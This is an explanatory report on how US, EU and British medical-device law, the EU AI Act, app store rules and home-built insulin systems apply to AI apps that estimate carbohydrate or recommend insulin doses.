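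The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, which lists future software changes that the regulator authorises in advance and the tests each must pass. UpDoc's plan allows its maker to add carbohydrate counting and corrections for glucose before meals. It also covers new insulin products, other languages, changes to the screens and new ways of entering data. Before release, every change must pass all its automated software tests, and clinical experts must review it. Some changes also need further usability testing.

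Deterministic dosing does not protect against a wrong input. Once UpDoc counts carbohydrate, a patient with a ratio of 10 g per unit might say "fifteen grams" and the software might record 50. It would then calculate a dose of 5 units instead of 1.5. The plan requires data imported from another source to match manually entered values exactly. This check would catch a copying error, but it would still pass an exact copy of a patient's wrong estimate, such as 60 g for a 40 g meal.

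The plan doesn't mention photos or having the language model estimate carbohydrate. One of its categories lets UpDoc obtain an existing input by a new method, such as getting glucose readings from another app. Estimating 90 g of carbohydrate from "a big plate of pasta" would create new information rather than transfer existing information, so it probably falls outside the plan and would need a new review. This interpretation is based on the summary, and the full plan may be more specific.

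### Five hard cases

The classifications below apply the published guidance to invented or simplified products. They are not FDA decisions.

| Product | Likely status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Calorie app for weight management | Not a device | A claim to treat obesity or diabetes |
| Carbohydrate app marketed to people with diabetes | Depends on the claims, and often unclear | Any suggestion that the figure is for insulin dosing |
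| Photo app that recommends insulin doses | Device under active oversight | Very little, if patients use it |
| Glucose-sensor app that only describes the meal | The meal log is probably not a device function, although the sensor is a device | Software that interprets the meal's effect on glucose |
| General chatbot | Probably not a device | Marketing or features for insulin treatment |

The carbohydrate app is the hardest to classify. With the slogan "Eat a balanced diet, which may help you live well with type 2 diabetes", it is close to the FDA's calorie-tracker example. "Know your carbs before you bolus" would make the app a device, because the maker presents the figure as part of insulin treatment. "The carb counter for type 1 diabetes" falls between the two, because it doesn't mention insulin but most of the app's users would need the carbohydrate figure to work out their dose.

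The maker's best defence is the FDA's enforcement discretion for software that helps patients manage a disease without suggesting specific treatments. An estimate such as "This meal contains 60 g" doesn't tell anyone how much insulin to take. But the FDA reserves this discretion for low-risk software and focuses its oversight on functions that could endanger a patient if they fail. A large carbohydrate overestimate can endanger a patient, so the case for oversight seems stronger, but no example in either of the January documents settles the question.

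A "not for insulin dosing" line in the terms of use probably wouldn't settle an app's intended use either. The FDA expects a wellness product's instructions, advertising and other marketing to be consistent with its stated purpose. In one of the agency's examples, the maker of a glucose-estimating wearable warns people with diabetes and prediabetes not to use it, and the agency accepts the purpose as wellness. The product still fails the low-risk test because its microneedles pierce the skin. A food app doesn't pierce the skin, but a company that advertises one to people with diabetes can't credibly tell them not to use it.

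The dose-recommending photo app is much easier to classify because it does what the FDA's bolus-calculator example does, with a photo as an added input. If it uses CGM data, it would probably fall under the regulation for insulin therapy adjustment devices. If it doesn't, it might follow the same regulatory route as T1D1. Either way, the FDA would have good reason to review the photo estimate, because the app itself uses it to calculate an insulin dose.

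The Smart Food Log in Dexcom's G7 app, as Craig described it, resembles the sensor app in the table. A description such as "chicken with rice and salad" is close to the diet records that the FDA doesn't define as devices, even when people with diabetes keep them. The policy treats each function separately, so a diary doesn't become a device function just because it is in the same app as a CGM. If the software also explained how the rice had changed the glucose curve, it would be analysing sensor data for a medical purpose.

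The closest precedent for the chatbot in the 2022 policy is the general-purpose product. For example, an app that turns a phone into a magnifying glass is not a device unless its maker intends it for medical purposes. By analogy, a chatbot sold for writing, programming and everyday questions doesn't become a device when one user asks about insulin. If another company builds a dosing app on the same model, that company is the device manufacturer, even if it only sells access through a website.

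Comerge needed clearance for an app that applies the standard bolus formula with settings from a health professional. A general chatbot can do the same calculation with whatever settings the user types, yet it probably needs no clearance as long as its maker doesn't intend it for that use. The maker could argue that it can't seek clearance for every question people might ask, but its position would be weaker if it advertised help with diabetes treatment or added a feature that stored the user's insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio.

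### FDA action since January 2026

On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Reuter (2026) reported on 3 November that patients, health care providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposed framework that classifies devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A carbohydrate estimator that shows a number for the user to check would rank low on independence but high on consequences if the user doses from it. An app that sent the same estimate directly to an insulin pump would rank high on both.

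But the two-axis idea might not cover the products in the gap. The discussion paper is about medical devices, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the idea, wants the FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. The risk assessment would then still not apply to a wellness app or a general chatbot, even when people use its figures to dose insulin. The paper doesn't change any rules, so the classifications above still depend on the 2022 policy and the January guidance.

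## Intended purpose in Europe and Britain, app stores and home-built systems

European regulation, like the FDA's, starts with what a maker says its product is for. The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines this "intended purpose" as the use the maker describes on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material and in the clinical evaluation, the file of evidence on safety and performance. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The Regulation's preamble excludes software for lifestyle and well-being.

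The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of representatives of all member states, explains how to apply these rules in *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), known as MDCG 2019-11. The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced a revised version on 17 June 2025. The guidance isn't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Regulation means.

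### Is a carbohydrate estimator a device?

The guidance sets out five questions. For an app that turns a photo into grams of carbohydrate, the answers are:

1. Is it software? Yes. It turns input data into output data, and the guidance gives a JPEG image as an example of input.
2. Is it an accessory to a device, or does it drive or influence one? Usually not. But an estimator made to fill in the carbohydrate field of a particular dose calculator could be an accessory, and the Regulation covers accessories too.
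3. Does it do more than store, send or look up data? Yes. Finding cooked rice in a food table is a simple search, but judging how much rice is on the plate creates new information.
4. Does it act for the benefit of an individual patient? Yes, if a person with diabetes uses it for their own meal. A general food table does not.
5. Does it have a medical purpose? That depends on the maker's statements.

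Only the fifth answer is disputable. As under the FDA's policy, a slogan about a balanced diet points to a lifestyle purpose and one about boluses points to treatment. MDCG states that risk of harm is not a criterion for whether software is a device, so an app that returns 484 g for a plate of paella doesn't become a device because it is dangerous. The FDA, by contrast, makes low risk a condition of its wellness policy.

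A maker's statements about its app can conflict, as they did for SNAQ, the photo app from the Bern trials. According to Diabettech's *Snaq. A diabetes AI to help you carb count. Badly*, its marketing invited people to count carbohydrate by taking a picture and to see their glucose after meals. A 2022 post on the company's blog ranked it the top carbohydrate-counting app for people with diabetes. Yet text inside the app warned users not to base clinical decisions on its output. Many people with type 1 diabetes count carbohydrate mainly to work out a bolus, so a regulator could reasonably give the advertising more weight than the warning, although the maker could answer that people also count to learn how foods affect them.

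The mySugr calculator has a clearer purpose. It carries a CE mark, which is the maker's declaration that a product meets EU law. Users enter the carbohydrate themselves, so its purpose includes calculating the dose but not estimating the meal. Under the guidance, software that recommends insulin doses to a patient is a device, whether the insulin comes from a pump, a pen or a syringe, so a photo app that recommends a dose would also be a device.

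### Rule 11, premise by premise

Rule 11 of the Regulation usually determines the risk class of software that qualifies as a device. Software that provides information used for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa or IIb, and all other software is in class I.

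The first premise is that the estimate is information used to make a treatment decision. This holds even if the software only reports that a lunch contains 60 g of carbohydrate and the user decides on the insulin, because the rule covers information used in the decision, whether or not the software recommends anything. A May 2025 draft of the revised guidance, MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), describes this part of the rule as generally applicable to all medical device software. An estimator that is a device because its maker intends it for insulin dosing is therefore very hard to place below class IIa.

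Few apps fall into Class I, but the draft includes one that calculates fertile days for people trying to conceive. The maker of a meal-planning app for type 2 diabetes that makes no claim about dosing might argue that its product is comparable.

The second premise concerns the harm that a wrong decision may cause. A large overestimate can lead to severe hypoglycaemia, so Street, in Diabettech, reads the rule as pointing to class IIb. Read literally, the rule could point to a higher class, because severe hypoglycaemia can kill. The draft limits this to cases where decisions based on wrong information are "reasonably likely" to have such an impact, but does not specify how likely that is.

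The draft also has an illustrative table, which combines the patient's situation with the importance of the information:

| Situation | Information treats or diagnoses | Information drives clinical management | Information informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Class III | Class IIb | Class IIa |
| Serious | Class IIb | Class IIa | Class IIa |
| Non-serious | Class IIa | Class IIa | Class IIa |

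A carbohydrate estimate in grams for calculating a bolus seems to fit the middle column of the table. The estimator is then in class IIa if insulin-treated diabetes counts as a serious situation, and class IIb if it counts as critical. The table can therefore give a lower class than the wording of Rule 11, which is based on the harm itself. Class IIb seems more appropriate for a tool intended for insulin dosing, because a plausible error of 20 or 30 g can cause the harm described in the rule, though a manufacturer could reasonably argue for IIa.

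Connecting the estimator to a pump could raise the class further. Software that drives or influences a device takes at least that device's class, and Rule 22 puts closed-loop systems in class III. An estimator that sends its estimate in grams directly to a closed-loop system might end up in class III. The same could still apply if the user enters the number by hand, because the guidance's definition includes software that controls a device "via the operator". The argument would be much weaker if the maker didn't present the estimator for use with any particular pump.

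### What a notified body examines

The difference between class I and class IIa matters most to a maker. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, explains that makers certify only class I devices themselves. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must assess devices in higher classes.

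The notified body audits the maker's quality management system and reviews technical files, including the risk analysis and clinical evaluation. It samples those files more often for devices in higher risk classes. Class III devices also need a clinical investigation, with some exceptions.

A notified body normally reviews the maker's evidence rather than testing meals itself. The Regulation sets no maximum error in grams for carbohydrate estimates, so the maker has to propose one and justify it. Besides the average error, a reviewer would need the share of large overestimates and the results of repeated requests.

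An app might combine a photo estimator with a dose calculator and present only the calculator as a medical device. Under the May 2025 draft, makers can separate medical from non-medical modules, but can't leave out a function that the medical module needs to work. A maker could argue that the calculator doesn't need the photo module because users can type in the grams, but under the draft makers should also consider how the software acquires its input data, which here means the photo estimate.

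Makers must also reconsider the classification when they change the software. If a maker adds a "suggest my bolus" button to a calorie diary, the new function is a medical device even though the food recognition behind it hasn't changed.

### A reform that might not lower the class

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Rule 11 as part of a wider simplification of device law. A Commission official quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, said the aim was to match software's class to its clinical risk and avoid putting software with limited impact on patients in too high a class. Baker McKenzie expects lower classes for some software, which would then no longer need a notified body (*The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic*, 2025).

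The proposed rule puts software in class I by default, with broad exceptions. As COCIR quotes it, software for a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration is in class IIb. Class IIa covers software that only informs decisions in a serious situation and software for a non-serious situation. COCIR concludes that no software would be left in class I. An estimator used for insulin dosing would probably stay in class IIb, because the strictest applicable part of the rule prevails.

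COCIR also objects that a maker could get a lower class by writing "informs" instead of "drives" in its intended purpose. "Informs" would be hard to defend for a carbohydrate estimate used to choose a bolus. The international definitions that COCIR cites use the word for information that does not trigger an immediate or near-term action, but a person may inject within minutes of reading the estimate.

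COCIR would rather base the class on whether a health professional oversees the output. Its members sell many products to hospitals, where professionals usually oversee the output. No professional oversees a mealtime estimate, so COCIR's version would put it in class IIb for a serious situation and class III for a critical one.

The current Rule 11 still applies. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's position largely keeps the Commission's proposal. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) must then agree on a text.

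### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. An estimator in class IIa or above would therefore be high-risk, while a self-certified class I app or a lifestyle app would not be by this route.

Some of the duties address problems specific to photo estimates. Makers of high-risk systems must state accuracy levels in the instructions, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it and know they may trust it too much. The Act doesn't set an acceptable error in grams either.

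None of these duties apply to medical devices yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, covering quality management.

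The date could matter less than it seems, because the device reform would also change the AI Act's list of product laws, on which the high-risk status of devices depends, as the title of the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* shows. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the warning is relevant to an estimator whose underlying model can change without notice.

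### Britain

In Great Britain, the medicines regulator, the MHRA, has applied the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. Great Britain did not adopt the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which Northern Ireland follows. Intended purpose matters under both sets of rules. In its software guidance, the MHRA gives dose calculations as an example of decision support that is usually a device.

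The main difference is in how software is classified. The 2002 regulations have no Rule 11, and software that fits none of their more specific rules falls into class I. A maker might therefore be able to self-certify a carbohydrate estimator for sale in Great Britain but need a notified body to assess it for sale in Northern Ireland or the EU. The MHRA has said it plans to move much of this software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices, so a British user may have an app that a notified body in the EU has assessed.

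### What an app store can check

Apple's guideline 1.4.2 covers drug dosage calculators. According to Diabettech's summary, they must come from the drug's manufacturer, a hospital, a university, a health insurer, a pharmacy or another approved entity, or have approval from the FDA or one of its counterparts abroad. Apple says this is because it needs to be sure of long-term support for the app.

A photo app that recommends units of insulin clearly falls under Apple's rule. An app that only estimates carbohydrate, such as "60 g", probably doesn't, because it calculates no drug dose. Meeting the rule doesn't show that an app is legal. A university's app could meet it because a university made the app, and still need assessment by a notified body under EU law.

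Google Play's health policy is more general than Apple's dosage rule. Developers declare their app's health functions, and the policy bars medical functions that are misleading or potentially harmful.

An app store can verify who the developer is, ask for a certificate, read the listing and see whether the app displays a dose. It can't easily check whether the carbohydrate figures are right, because a reviewer who photographs a sandwich gets a plausible number but has nothing to compare it with. If the estimate comes from a model on a remote server, the developer or the AI company can also change that model after the review without submitting a new version of the app.

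### Home-built insulin systems

Some people with diabetes build their own automated insulin delivery systems. They download open-source code and compile it on their own computer into an app that controls a commercial pump using CGM readings. Some of these open-source projects are now adding AI features that estimate carbohydrate.

Street accepts that such a system is a medical device by function. In Diabettech, he argues that the Regulation nevertheless doesn't reach it, because nobody places it on the market. The project publishes source code, and each person manufactures a device for their own use. He applies this reasoning to different ways of adding AI:

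| Arrangement | Street's reading | How well the legal text supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Users compile the code and paste answers from a chatbot | No device supplied | Well |
| Users compile the code and connect their own account with an AI company | No device supplied | Well, since who pays for the model is irrelevant |
| Someone distributes a compiled app | Device supplied | Well for a public release, less clearly for a few friends |
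| A project runs an AI service for its users | Device supplied, even if users compile the app | Depends on the service's purpose and whether it is a commercial activity |

Street's argument about source code is stronger if it rests on readiness for use. Under the Regulation, software can be a device, and MDCG defines software as a set of instructions that turns input into output, without distinguishing source code from a compiled app. But a device is "put into service" only when the final user receives it ready for use. Code that a person must spend an evening configuring and compiling is not ready for use, while a script that does this after two clicks comes much closer, even though the user technically still builds the app.

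Street's claim that distributing a compiled app crosses a line is well founded, because such an app is ready for use. He notes that TestFlight, Apple's service for sharing test versions, gives Apple a list of the internal testers who received the app. He adds that people who distribute modified versions are not among the entities from which Apple accepts dosage calculators.

Street concludes that anyone who builds all or part of a system for somebody else becomes a manufacturer, but the Regulation is narrower. It defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a device, or has it made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. It defines making a device available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. Street is right that charging nothing is no defence, but he leaves out the requirement of commercial activity. A company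 that gives the app away to attract customers meets that requirement, but a mother who compiles it for her seven-year-old does not.

Volunteers who run a free AI service for thousands of people are the hardest case. MDCG states that software can be a device wherever it runs, so moving the model to a server doesn't take it outside the rules. If the project presents the service as a way to calculate boluses, its purpose is medical. The volunteers could still argue that they aren't engaged in commercial activity. An authority could answer that regular, organised supply on that scale is close enough to commercial activity, or that the software has been "put into service", a term whose definition doesn't mention commerce.

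Street suggests that the prompt behind such a service becomes the statement of its purpose. The Regulation's definition of intended purpose lists labels, instructions, promotional material and statements, and the clinical evaluation, but not prompts. A published prompt such as "estimate the carbohydrate so that the user can bolus" would be strong evidence of the maker's intention. But a prompt that forbids dosing advice wouldn't outweigh a promise of help with insulin on the service's website.

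Street's reading also relies on EU guidance, so it can't settle the legal position of a project that operates only in Great Britain. The records a hosted service needs to monitor its estimates are health data under both European and British data protection law, and someone has to be legally responsible for them. An informal group of volunteers may have nobody in that role.
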